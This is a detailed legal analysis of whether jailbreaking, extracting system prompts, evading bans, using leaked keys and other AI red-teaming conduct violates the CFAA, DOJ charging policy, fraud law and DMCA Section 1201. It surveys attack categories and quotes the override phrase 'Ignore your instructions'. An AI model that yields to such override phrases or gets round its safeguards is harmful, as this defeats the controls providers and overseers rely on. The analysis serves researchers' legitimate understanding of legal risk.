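The arguments about areas and gates do not protect a subscriber from a charge of intentional damage under section 1030(a)(5)(A). Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) examined this offense and the access offense in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, before the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren*. They asked whether each kind of attack would be illegal if carried out by a legitimate user of a paid machine-learning service, such as image recognition, with terms like Google's. They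 gave two answers for the access offense because some appeals courts then required a person to bypass a technological barrier, while others also counted breaches of written terms.

| Attack | Access offense, narrow reading | Access offense, broad reading | Intentional damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: altering an input to get a wrong response | No | No | No |
| Reprogramming: making the system do a task its makers did not intend | No | Yes | Yes |
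| Poisoning: corrupting the data from which the system learns | No | Possible | Yes |
| Supply chain: tampering with a model before users download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Software flaws: exploiting bugs in the programs around the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose a narrow reading, and it did reject liability based on improper purpose. The column for the narrow reading is therefore more useful today. It favors red-teamers because an attack made up only of queries bypasses no technological barrier, though the column assumes that only technological barriers count. The column for the broad reading is also out of date because Anthropic and OpenAI now expressly forbid bypassing their safeguards. It treated evasion as lawful because the terms it assumed did not forbid it.

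The answers on damage are harder to accept, because a modern jailbreak could belong in either of the first two rows. It gets a wrong response from the system, as in evasion, where researchers added harmless code to ransomware and Cylance's antivirus software passed it as safe. It also makes the system do something unintended, as in reprogramming, where researchers got an image classifier to count squares. In both attacks, the researchers sent inputs and observed the results. Yet Siva Kumar and colleagues found damage only in reprogramming, which they considered a violation on its face because it impairs the system's integrity.

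Four years later, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, who had all worked on the earlier paper, put more weight on whether an attack affects other users. Obtaining hidden instructions or private training data is unlikely to count as damage, because courts generally distinguish damage from leaks of confidential information. Disrupting the service for other people, even temporarily, is damage. In *Pulte Homes*, a federal appeals court accepted that a union's campaign had caused damage by reducing a company's ability to send and receive calls and emails. An attack that leaves the model giving false or biased answers to other customers would probably count as damage too.

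This line is more sensible, and most jailbreaks don't cross it, since their effects ordinarily end with the conversation. The exceptions would be attacks that overload the service, corrupt memory shared with other users, or affect later training. Albert and colleagues point out that even then, the developer might have trouble proving that a prompt caused the change, because advanced models also develop behavior nobody foresaw.

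They also suggest that the cost of responding to a leak could be enough for liability under section 1030(a)(5)(C). That appears to be a mistake, because the offense requires damage as well as loss.

It is also unclear whether an English sentence can be the "program, information, code, or command" that section 1030(a)(5)(A) requires. One court has defined the phrase as something a person can send to a computer to make it do something, which would include a prompt. But at a 2008 hearing, a federal judge in Massachusetts thought the words had a more technical meaning. The state's transit authority had argued that MIT students would violate the provision by giving a conference talk on how to ride the subway for free. The case settled before the judge could write an opinion.

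Albert and colleagues also argue that punishing people under the CFAA for typing plain English might conflict with the First Amendment, and that courts try to read statutes in ways that avoid such conflicts. The argument has some force against a charge based on a sentence like "Ignore your instructions". But similar challenges have not been particularly successful, and a court could decide that a prompt works like computer code, which the government has more freedom to regulate.

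### How the arguments apply to subscribers, banned users and borrowed keys

A subscriber who jailbreaks a model from her own paid account probably does not violate the CFAA. She has permission to use the service, she doesn't bypass any identity check, and the rule of lenity favors her. This answer is moderately certain, because a judge could still accept the comparison with SQL injection or find that a policy had closed part of the service. The fact most likely to change it is what the prompt reached. If the prompt made the model retrieve another customer's stored records, she probably exceeded her authorized access.

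Vetting programs can also affect whether getting past a safeguard is unauthorized access. An ordinary subscriber who jailbreaks the standard version of a model has not passed herself off as an approved customer, even if she gets text similar to what approved customers can get. But if she gets the system to treat her account as an approved one, she has bypassed authentication, and her access is probably unauthorized.

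Perplexity's victory over Amazon does not help a red-teamer, because she directs her prompts to the provider's servers. Smith also reasoned that an AI assistant is a tool and that only a person can access a computer under the statute. A researcher who runs automated attack software would therefore probably be held responsible for what it sends.

Obtaining the hidden instructions is a closer case. They are a document that existed before the attack and that its owner meant to keep private, so they fit the Court's language about "off limits" information much better than a freshly generated answer does. But the model receives them in the same stream as the subscriber's message, and she gets them by asking, without opening any file. This is still probably not unauthorized access, though confidence in that conclusion is low. The conclusion would change if she took the text from a protected server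 or configuration file.

OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot, sued its competitor Pathway Medical, accusing it of trying to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions. Pathway argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the CFAA does not apply to a public site that people can use without logging in. It added that OpenEvidence had not alleged that Pathway obtained anything, and that the cost of blocking Pathway's accounts was not the kind of technological harm the statute covers.

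The argument about public sites is weaker for a service that requires an account. A researcher whose extraction succeeds can't rely on the argument that Pathway obtained nothing, and prosecutors can charge an attempt even if the extraction fails. OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), so these arguments were not tested in that case.

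Opening a new account after a ban is legally riskier than a clever jailbreak, though it takes no technical skill. Kerr would ask what a reasonable person would understand the ban to mean. If it means "don't do that", the user may open another account and use it properly, but if it means "go away and never come back", using another account is unauthorized. He applies this test to the activist Aaron Swartz, whom prosecutors charged over mass downloads of academic articles through MIT's network. MIT had blocked Swartz repeatedly by the time he wired his laptop to the network in a basement closet, and Kerr thinks he had received a clear signal.

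A red-teamer who returns after an unmistakable, complete ban probably does violate the CFAA, at least if the service requires a login. The main support is *Power Ventures*, but confidence is moderate because that case concerned access through accounts that users had willingly shared, not a banned person who signed up again. The wording of the notice matters most. She has some room to argue if an automated message suspended one account for one breach, though less under Anthropic's express rule against returning after a ban. She has very little if a lawyer's letter told her to stay off the service altogether. If anyone can use the model without an account, she can argue from *hiQ* that no authorization was necessary.

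A red-teamer should not assume that a banned account is safe to use just because the password still works. Kerr cites *United States v. Steele* (2014), in which a former employee kept using a backdoor account after he resigned. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the company's failure to change the password did not mean it wanted him to continue.

A person who finds an access key in public code and uses it very probably violates the CFAA, whether or not she then jailbreaks anything. Although anyone could see the key, the provider issued it to one customer, who exposed it by mistake. A CAPTCHA is different because the site itself shows every visitor what to type. Kerr treats an intercepted login cookie, a long number a browser uses to prove that its user has logged in, as a password because it identifies a particular account. An access key also identifies a particular account.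 The answer would change if the provider had released the key for public use, for example in a demonstration.

The law is much less certain when a researcher borrows a key from a willing colleague. Under Kerr's rule, the borrower is authorized only when she acts on the account holder's behalf, as an agent. That would cover a research assistant who uses her supervisor's key to run the supervisor's experiments, but not a researcher who borrows a key for her own project, even with the account holder's consent. The Third Circuit's decision in *NRA Group* points toward a more lenient result, but it concerned employees in a dispute with their own employer. Borrowing a key with the account holder's consent is probably not a CFAA violation, though confidence in that conclusion is low, and a direct objection from the provider could reverse it, as Facebook's did in *Power Ventures*.

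## The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

A red-teamer who uses a leaked access key, or who returns after an unmistakable ban, probably violates the CFAA, but federal prosecutors can still decline to charge her. Since May 2022 they have had written instructions on when to do so, in section *9-48.000* of the Justice Manual, the Department of Justice's handbook for its lawyers. In its announcement, the department described the policy as the first to direct prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research.

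The policy was still in force in late 2026. The version on the department's website in May 2026 carried the original date and apparently differed from the original text only in a cross-reference to national-security rules. In October, Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quoted one of the policy's requirements as current, and there was no public sign of an amendment by early December.

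### What federal prosecutors should decline to charge

Under the policy, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research, even if there is enough evidence to convict. This is the last of eight factors for deciding whether a prosecution is worthwhile. Prosecutors weigh the other seven, which include the sensitivity of the system and the effect on the victim.

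For a subscriber who jailbreaks a model, other parts of the policy matter more, because they apply whatever her motive was. The department will not charge someone with exceeding authorized access unless code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as files, folders, user accounts or databases, and the defendant entered an area that was unconditionally closed to her. The department has thus largely adopted, for its own charging decisions, the technological test that the Supreme Court left open in footnote 8 of *Van Buren*. It kept a narrow exception for contracts and policies that forbid all access to a particular file, folder, database or account. Presumably, a contract can then determine who may open a folder, but code must still create the folder.

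Prosecutors also cannot bring such a charge solely because someone broke the terms of a web service open to the general public. The policy includes services that offer free or paid registration "without human intervention", as ordinary chatbot subscriptions do. A jailbreaker using her own account is therefore well protected from this federal charge without having to prove that she was doing research. The protection is weaker in programs where employees approve each applicant, and it does not cover getting into another customer's account.

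The department's policy allows a charge of access without authorization only if nobody with the power to grant permission had authorized the defendant under any circumstances. Someone who borrows a colleague's key can argue that the colleague had that power, although the provider's terms suggest otherwise, but this argument isn't available to someone who finds a leaked key.

The department also will not argue that a user's permission ended automatically when she broke a rule. Its examples include using a pseudonym on a social network that bans them and creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites, much as the academics in *Sandvig* planned to do. But if the owner expressly revokes permission, for example in a clear cease-and-desist letter that the user receives and understands, the department considers her unauthorized from then on. It is less clear whether an automated suspension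 notice has the same effect, since it may close only one account.

Prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made her access unauthorized. Their evidence can include written warnings, her own statements, or technology meant to keep her out, even if it failed. A red-teamer's notes on how she planned a jailbreak should not be enough on their own, because the policy requires knowing access to a closed computer or area, which it distinguishes from misusing a service she was allowed to use.

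These limits apply only to offenses that depend on unauthorized access, so they do not cover intentional damage under section 1030(a)(5)(A). The instruction on good-faith research applies to any CFAA prosecution, but a person who meant to cause damage would have difficulty meeting the policy's definition of such research.

Prosecutors must consult the department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section before bringing charges. If that section recommends against a charge of exceeding authorized access, prosecutors need approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office. A local prosecutor who wanted to test a new theory about jailbreaking would have to persuade specialists first.

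### The definition of good-faith security research

The department took its definition of good-faith research from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The definition has three requirements, covering the researcher's purpose, methods and use of the results. It does not require the owner's permission, which makes sense because a researcher with permission would have little need for the policy.

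A researcher's purpose in accessing the computer must be "solely" the good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a "security flaw or vulnerability". Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation criticized the word "solely" in comments to SC Media, and called the policy "a good start" but no substitute for reforming the statute. Most researchers also hope for a publication, a job or a reward. It would be odd if those hopes disqualified them, since the department encourages companies to invite reports from outsiders. A start-up that attacks a rival's model partly to warn the public and partly to win customers runs a greater risk of being disqualified.

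She must also work in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". "Designed" refers to how she planned the work, so an unforeseen accident should not disqualify her. Someone testing whether a chatbot leaks personal data would be safer using her own test accounts and stopping once she has shown the leak exists. The clause does not mention harm to the company, but prosecutors consider that separately when they weigh the effect on the victim.

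Finally, she must use what she learns "primarily" to promote the security or safety of that class of devices, machines or online services, or of the people who use them. "Primarily" is looser than "solely", so it allows a conference talk that also helps her career. The definition sets no deadline for telling the provider and does not forbid publication, but publishing a working attack before the provider can respond makes it harder to claim that the work promoted anyone's safety.

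Under the policy, a person who looks for security holes in order to extort the owner is not acting in good faith, even if she calls the work research. Collecting a reward that a company has advertised is not extortion. An unsolicited request for a "consulting fee" before revealing the flaw could look like either, depending on what she threatens to do if the company refuses.

### Whether testing an AI system counts as security research

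A prompt that makes a chatbot reveal another customer's address clearly exposes a security flaw. The department describes its goals under the CFAA as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored information, and this prompt breaches confidentiality.

Research on jailbreaks that produce malware or weapons instructions probably qualifies under the policy, though this is less clear because these jailbreaks expose nobody's stored information. Providers build filters specifically to prevent such misuse, and a way around those filters is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense.

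A study of biased or toxic output may well not qualify as good-faith research under the policy. Suppose a researcher tests whether a model writes weaker job references for women. The model may be running exactly as its developers configured it, and nobody has broken into anything. She could argue that discriminatory output makes the service unsafe for its users, but the word "safety" appears only in the clause about how she uses her results. The clause about purpose still requires a security flaw or vulnerability.

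Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, raised this problem on NPR in 2024. In *Justice Department is being urged to protect researchers testing AI platforms*, McLaughlin reported Cohen's view that security research did not necessarily include testing AI for bias and discrimination. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, in an analysis for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, extend the concern to inaccuracy, toxicity, copyright infringement and synthetic intimate imagery. They add that companies generally write their flaw-reporting policies to exclude such problems.

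In practice the gap is narrower than this suggests. A bias study conducted through an ordinary account consists mostly of permitted questions, and the policy's limits on access charges protect it whether or not it counts as security research. The gap matters once the provider has told the researcher to stay away, because she then needs the good-faith instruction. A company embarrassed by her findings has an obvious reason to exclude her.

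### Requests to cover AI testing expressly

HackerOne runs a platform through which companies pay outsiders to find flaws in their systems, and it also sells AI red-teaming, so it has a commercial interest in the question. In April 2024 it wrote to Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco and two other officials. In its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024), HackerOne asked the department to protect good-faith AI red-teaming for harms other than security flaws, while making clear that extortion and taking large volumes of data remained unprotected. It also asked for common expectations about how independent testers should behave, and for changes to cybersecurity information-sharing rules so that organizations could exchange information about other AI failures.

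The department came closest to an answer in a speech that October, six months after its letter to the Copyright Office supporting protection for AI bias research. In *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, the head of the Criminal Division said AI red-teaming protects against discrimination and other harmful output as well as security failures. She announced a revision of the department's 2017 advice on how organizations should receive reports of flaws, so that it would cover AI systems. She also invited researchers to raise concerns about how criminal statutes might apply to good-faith AI red-teaming. HackerOne (2024) welcomed the speech, but Argentieri announced no change to the charging policy.

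The Department of Justice does not seem to have released the revised advice. *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems* (2017) is apparently still the only published version, and the department has archived Argentieri's speech with a warning that its contents may be outdated. In October 2025, HackerOne told the White House science office in *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government had still not extended protection to this wider research.

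Three months later, HackerOne offered companies a voluntary alternative. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies that adopt the framework promise not to take legal action over authorized AI research, and to support researchers if third parties do. This promise can give researchers permission they would otherwise lack, but only for the systems of companies that join.

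On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' controls over "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force behind the guidance, encouraged companies and others to "welcome independent testing", but the announcement offered the testers no protection. Robinson (2026) explains in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the guidance supplements the part of the Justice Manual on corporate compliance programs, which is separate from the CFAA policy.

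### Courts, private plaintiffs and state prosecutors

The policy is guidance for government lawyers and does not bind courts. Under its closing paragraph, defendants gain no rights they could enforce in litigation with the United States. If prosecutors charge a researcher anyway, she can cite the policy when asking them to reconsider, but she can't use it as a defense at trial. The department can also withdraw or rewrite the policy without Congress's approval, which is one reason to put its protections in a statute. In *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, a note to clients, the law firm Jenner & Block questioned how much the policy changed the department's practice and cautioned researchers about relying on it.

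The policy also does not stop a company from suing. A provider that can prove $5,000 in losses may bring a civil CFAA claim against a researcher whom federal prosecutors would decline to charge.

State prosecutors are free to ignore the policy too. One of its eight factors is whether another jurisdiction is likely to prosecute effectively if the federal government declines. California matters most for AI because Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered there. Section 502 of the California Penal Code applies, among other things, to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and, without permission, takes, copies or uses data from it. Its definition of access includes instructing a computer, causing output from it and communicating with it, which closely fits prompting a model.

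In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit contrasted California's offense with the CFAA. The state offense requires knowing access, but the access need not be unauthorized, because the law focuses on taking or using data without permission. A subscriber's best federal argument, that she never entered a closed part of the system, is therefore less useful in California. She would have to argue that the provider permitted her to obtain the model's answers, and a prosecutor could reply that the provider's terms did not permit jailbroken ones. It is unclear who would win if the only evidence were a breach of the terms.

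This offense carries a maximum prison term of three years, compared with one year for a first federal offense of obtaining information without aggravating factors. The law also applies to people outside California, because it treats a person who reaches a California computer from another place as having accessed it in both places. An owner who suffers damage or loss can also sue under section 502 without meeting the federal $5,000 threshold. Facebook sued Power Ventures under the section, and the Ninth Circuit found Power liable under both it and the CFAA.

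### Fraud liability for deceptive research

The policy covers only the CFAA. The Congressional Research Service points out that federal prosecutors can use several other statutes to charge conduct involving computers. Fraud law is the most relevant of these when research depends on deception.

Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler came to this subject while planning a study of commercial systems that check internet users' ages. They wanted participants to try simple disguises and a variety of identity cards. They designed the study to avoid unauthorized access, but they would still have had to give the systems false information. They found that the obstacle was fraud law, not the CFAA, partly because the plan involved government identity documents.

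They define deception broadly, as a false or misleading statement about the researcher's identity, intentions or methods, made to a person or a system to get information or access or to measure the response. This includes false names and email addresses, other people's credentials, faked locations, and misleading prompts to a language model. By this definition, a red-teamer who falsely tells a chatbot that she is a nurse uses deception.

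That does not make her guilty of fraud. Federal wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, requires both an intent to defraud and a scheme to obtain money or property through lies that matter to the victim's decision. An earlier book on phishing argued that researchers lack this intent because they do not mean to profit from the people they deceive. Xiao and colleagues think the question is harder than that.

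Wire fraud is a poor fit for an ordinary jailbreak, which usually gets the researcher an answer and no money. It fits somewhat better when the researcher obtains a model's hidden instructions, since the Supreme Court treated a business's confidential information as property in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987). The risk is clearer for someone who invents multiple identities to collect free credits.

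Paying full price does not remove the risk. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a person can commit wire fraud by using material lies to bring about a transaction, even if he did not intend the victim to lose money. A red-teamer's risk therefore depends largely on whether her lie was material. A false name may not matter to a provider that gives an account to anyone with an email address, but it matters a great deal to one that has banned her or that screens applicants before giving them a less restricted model.

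The department's assurances about pseudonyms and fictional accounts do not help with this, because they address only whether such conduct violates the CFAA. A fake identity document is riskier still, since making or using one can itself be a crime, even for research.

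## Whether model safeguards are digital locks protected by copyright law

The Justice Department's charging policy does not cover Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act either. Congress passed the section in 1998, when film studios and record labels feared that one person with a decryption program could put perfect copies of a disc on the internet. Copyright law already prohibited the copying, and Section 1201 added legal protection for the digital locks meant to prevent it.

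A provider could try to claim that almost any safeguard around a hosted model is a digital lock protected by copyright law. That claim works only if the safeguard protects a copyrighted work, and for most jailbreaks that work is surprisingly hard to identify.

### The elements of a violation

Section 1201(a)(1) prohibits circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. A plaintiff therefore has to identify a copyrighted work, a measure that controls access to it, and an act of circumvention.

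Under the statute, a measure effectively controls access if it ordinarily "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Passwords and decryption both fit this definition. The measure does not have to be strong, so a red-teamer can't defend herself just by pointing out that a filter often fails. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), a case about a program that decrypted DVDs, the trial judge rejected the argument that the encryption was too weak to count.

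Section 1201 defines circumventing a measure as decrypting or descrambling a work, or otherwise acting to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. Stein (2025), a federal trial judge in New York, found a limit to these broad verbs in *Opinion & Order*, which dismissed a Section 1201 claim against OpenAI. The publisher Ziff Davis had put robots.txt files on its websites to ask automated crawlers to stay away from certain pages, and it alleged that OpenAI's crawler had ignored them. Stein reasoned that robots.txt does not control access to a website, just as a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass does not control access to a lawn. He also held that disregarding a request is not circumvention, because the defendant must disable or void the measure, as decrypting a work or hacking into a computer would.

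Section 1201(a)(2) separately bans making, offering to the public or providing a technology, product or service for getting past access controls. The ban applies if the tool's primary purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if its maker markets it for circumvention. Section 1201(b) similarly bans tools that defeat copy controls and other measures protecting a copyright owner's rights. Congress did not prohibit the act of bypassing a copy control, because ordinary copyright law already covers the copying that follows.

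### Damages and criminal penalties

Anyone injured by a violation can sue, and a court can order the defendant to stop and to pay the plaintiff's losses and any profits the defendant made from the violation. The plaintiff can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of losses and profits. The plaintiff does not have to show the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires.

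Damages are counted per act, so they can add up quickly for anyone who automates her testing. If a court treated each of 1,000 successful jailbreaks as a separate violation, the minimum award would be $200,000. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that SerpApi, a company that sells copies of Google's search results, calculated a minimum of $7.06 trillion for the queries Google accuses it of sending. A court may reduce or cancel the damages if the defendant proves that she did not know, and had no reason to know, that she was breaking the law. It must cancel them if a nonprofit educational institution proves the same.

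The criminal offense covers only willful acts for commercial or financial gain. A first conviction carries up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine, and both maximums double for later convictions. Nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions are exempt. A red-teamer who works for an advertised cash reward has a financial motive, but the company offering the reward has normally authorized the work.

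### The exceptions for encryption research and security testing

Section 1201 contains permanent exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but neither does much for someone who attacks a hosted model without permission.

Section 1201(g) makes an exception for research into flaws in encryption that protects copyrighted works. The researcher must have lawfully obtained an encrypted copy of a published work, must need to circumvent the encryption for her research, and must have made a good-faith effort to get permission first. She must not infringe copyright or break another law, including the CFAA. Courts also consider her training and whether she told the copyright owner what she found. A trained refusal is not encryption, and a customer of a hosted model has no copy of the model to study.

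The exception for security testing, in Section 1201(j), covers good-faith testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", but only if the owner or operator of the computer has authorized the testing, and an outside red-teamer lacks that authorization. Like the encryption exception, it excludes conduct that infringes copyright or violates the CFAA. One factor is whether the tester used the results solely to improve the owner's security or shared them directly with the developer, so someone who publishes a flaw before reporting it has a weak claim to the exception.

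Researchers without permission therefore depend mostly on temporary exemptions, which the Copyright Office recommends every three years.

### Which copyrighted work a safeguard might protect

A hosted model involves several things that a provider might call a work. They differ in whether copyright protects them and whether a safeguard controls access to them.

| Possible work | Does copyright protect it? | Do safeguards control access to it? |
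|---|---|---|
| The software that runs the model | Very likely, at least where people wrote the code | Account checks control who can use it; filters and refusals generally do not |
| The model's weights | Doubtful | Account checks control who can use them; other server security keeps people from copying them |
| The hidden instructions | Likely, if they are long and original enough | Arguably, where refusals or filters hold them back |
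| The training data | Often, but other people usually own the copyright | Only in some cases, and the provider needs the owners' authority |
| New text written by the model | Usually not | Filters may block it, but there is no protected work behind them |

Whether a safeguard controls access to the software depends largely on what "access" means. *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004) concerned an authentication check that made Lexmark printers reject other companies' cartridges. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the check did not control access to the printer's program, because anyone who bought a printer could read the program directly from its memory. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

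Users of a hosted model have no copy of its software they could open without logging in, because the software never leaves the provider's computers. A log-in can therefore control access to the software, at least if using a program counts as access to it. This helps a provider against someone who gets in without an account, but much less against a subscriber, whose account already entitles her to use the software. When she jailbreaks the model, she runs the same program on a different input and still doesn't see its code.

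Whether copyright protects a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is not settled. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that copyright requires a human author, and no person chooses the value of any particular weight. A provider could argue that its staff supplied the human authorship by designing the model and selecting its data. The answer hardly matters for an ordinary jailbreak, because the red-teamer does not obtain the weights.

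Hidden instructions are more likely to qualify for copyright protection, since a person often writes them. Copyright does not protect a bare command such as "answer in French", and it gives only limited protection to purely functional text. But an operator who writes several pages about a chatbot's personality and manner has probably created a protected work.

Training data contains many copyrighted books, articles and pictures, but most belong to someone other than the AI company. Section 1201(a) protects a measure only if it works with the copyright owner's authority. A novelist who never agreed to the use of her book in training has not obviously authorized a filter that keeps people from reading it.

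New output usually fails at the first element because it has no human author. Exceptions include an answer that reproduces a passage from a novel or preserves a user's own writing. SerpApi (2026) told a court in August that Google had not tried to revive its claims over non-copyrighted content, which SerpApi said included links and the answers written by Google's Gemini model. SerpApi's description is consistent with the human-author rule, but SerpApi is the defendant, and the court had not ruled specifically on AI-written answers.

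### Chamberlain, MDY and the connection to infringement

Courts also disagree about whether circumvention must have some connection to copyright infringement. The disagreement matters to red-teamers because getting a model to write malware or offensive text does not ordinarily infringe anyone's copyright.

Chamberlain made garage door openers whose software checked a changing code sent by the remote control, and it sued Skylink for selling a universal remote that opened the same doors. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled for Skylink. It held that Section 1201 prohibits only access that has a reasonable relationship to the protections copyright law provides, and that homeowners opening their own garages don't threaten those protections. The court reasoned that otherwise a manufacturer could add a little copyrighted code and a trivial lock to any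 product and control what its customers used with it.

In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit rejected this requirement. MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of the online game World of Warcraft. The game's owner, Blizzard, used software called Warden to scan players' computers for such programs at login and during play. The court held that players who used Glider did not infringe copyright, but it still held MDY liable for trafficking in a tool that got past Warden. It reasoned that Section 1201(b) concerns measures that protect "a right of a copyright owner", whereas Section 1201(a) concerns access to a protected work and does not mention those rights.

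*MDY* follows the statute's wording more closely, but *Chamberlain* better prevents results that Congress is very unlikely to have wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI would prefer to sue in their home state of California, where trial courts must follow *MDY*.

Even there, *MDY* still requires a copyrighted work. The court found that Warden did not control access to the game's code or its individual images and sounds, because players already had those on their own disks. Warden controlled access only to the live experience of moving through the game world, which depended on Blizzard's servers. A provider could argue that a conversation with a hosted model is also a live experience that depends on its servers. But Blizzard's artists and writers had created the game world, and nobody at the AI company composed the model's answer to a jailbreak.

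It is also unclear whether fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism and research, is a defense to circumvention. The Ninth Circuit did not decide the question in *MDY*. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Relitigating hiQ Labs and Scraping Through the Lens of DMCA 1201 Anti-Circumvention* that plaintiffs in scraping cases often argue that fair use is not a defense, which helps explain why they now prefer Section 1201 to an ordinary copyright claim.

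### Google and Reddit against SerpApi

Two recent lawsuits test the words of Section 1201 on a safeguard that, like many around AI models, admits some requests and blocks others.

In January 2025, Google introduced SearchGuard, which sends a JavaScript challenge to browsers it does not recognize. An ordinary browser solves the challenge without its user noticing, but an automated system sending queries in bulk usually fails. Google sued SerpApi in California in December 2025 for circumvention and trafficking. It alleges that SerpApi gets past SearchGuard by disguising its queries as human ones, and by solving a challenge once and sharing the resulting pass with many other machines.

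Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's whole complaint on July 20, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, many results pages contain no copyrighted content, and she dismissed the claims over those pages permanently because SearchGuard was not controlling access to any protected work. Other pages include licensed material, such as a photograph in an information panel. She dismissed the claims over those pages because Google had not alleged facts showing that SearchGuard operated with the owner's authority, but she allowed Google to try again.

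Google tried again in August, citing a license agreement with Reddit, agreements with two companies it did not name, and its own privacy policy. On November 9 the judge found all four insufficient. She did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*). Google had until November 30 to file a third version, and there was no public report of one by early December.

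Although Google lost, the judge accepted that disguising automated queries and sharing a solved challenge can be circumvention. She also held that people other than copyright owners can sue, and that providing a circumvention service can be trafficking even if the defendant doesn't sell it.

Reddit has done better in New York with a complaint about the same system. In October 2025, it sued SerpApi, two other scraping companies and the AI search company Perplexity. Reddit (2025) alleged that the three scrapers had collected almost three billion pages of Google results in two weeks of July 2025. On July 31, 2026, eleven days after Google's first defeat, Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed most of the claims against SerpApi and Perplexity to proceed.

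Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) summarizes Judge Engelmayer's reasoning. He found it plausible that some excerpts from Reddit posts were creative enough for copyright, because the rule against protecting short phrases applies to names and slogans of a few words, not passages of several sentences. He rejected the defendants' argument that SearchGuard could not control access to something any human visitor could read, and compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors. He also found that Reddit had alleged specific contract terms requiring Google to protect Reddit's content, whereas Google's first complaint had only mentioned licenses. He did not choose between *Chamberlain* and *MDY*, because he thought Reddit had alleged a sufficient connection to infringement either way.

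The judge dismissed Reddit's claim under Section 1201(b). SearchGuard limits who can reach the content but not what people do with it afterwards, so it is not a copy control.

The outcomes differ largely because of what each company alleged about copyright and the owners' permission. Both judges were deciding whether a complaint could proceed, and neither decision binds other courts. Reddit still has to prove its allegations. In *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, a commentary for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Stoltz (2026) warns that Reddit's suit threatens researchers and journalists who need automated tools to study what people post online.

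### Filters, account checks and rate limits

McCarthy argues that SearchGuard is not an access control. He compares it to a traffic cop because it manages how fast visitors arrive and with what software, which he considers different from locking up a work. If such controls counted, he says, any website could add a minor obstacle and use federal law to enforce its preferences. Engelmayer's decision goes against him on bot detection, but his distinction is still useful for sorting AI safeguards.

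An account check fits the statute most easily. It requires information, such as a password, and lets in only some people, like the door in Engelmayer's comparison. A check that separates vetted cybersecurity testers from ordinary subscribers would also fit, if there is a copyrighted work behind it.

A rate limit is more like McCarthy's traffic cop, because a customer who is refused can get an answer after a short wait. However, a red-teamer who avoids the limit by spreading her queries over many accounts and disguised internet addresses is acting much as SerpApi allegedly did. Her best argument is that the extra queries bring her only more AI-written text, and Google permanently lost its claims over pages without copyrighted content.

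Content filters and trained refusals fit the statutory definition of an access control least well, because the definition assumes an authorized way in, such as a password or a key, and a filter usually offers none. A provider could reply that the filter applies a process to each message and that a clever prompt avoids it. A filter also differs from robots.txt because it actually stops the request. Even if a court accepted the provider's argument, the provider would still have to identify the protected work.

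### Jailbreaks, hidden instructions and new accounts

A subscriber who jailbreaks a model from her own account probably does not violate Section 1201. The text she obtains is new and usually isn't copyrighted, and she was already allowed to use the software that produced it. This conclusion is somewhat more certain than the same conclusion under the CFAA, because it doesn't depend on what counts as a barrier to access.

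That conclusion would be less firm if her prompt made the model print something copyrighted, such as song lyrics. The provider would then need to show that the songwriter or publisher had authorized the filter, and Google has twice failed at this step. A filter that prevents a model from reproducing lyrics may also control copying rather than access, in which case Section 1201(b) would prohibit tools for defeating it but not her own act of bypassing it. She could still face an ordinary copyright claim.

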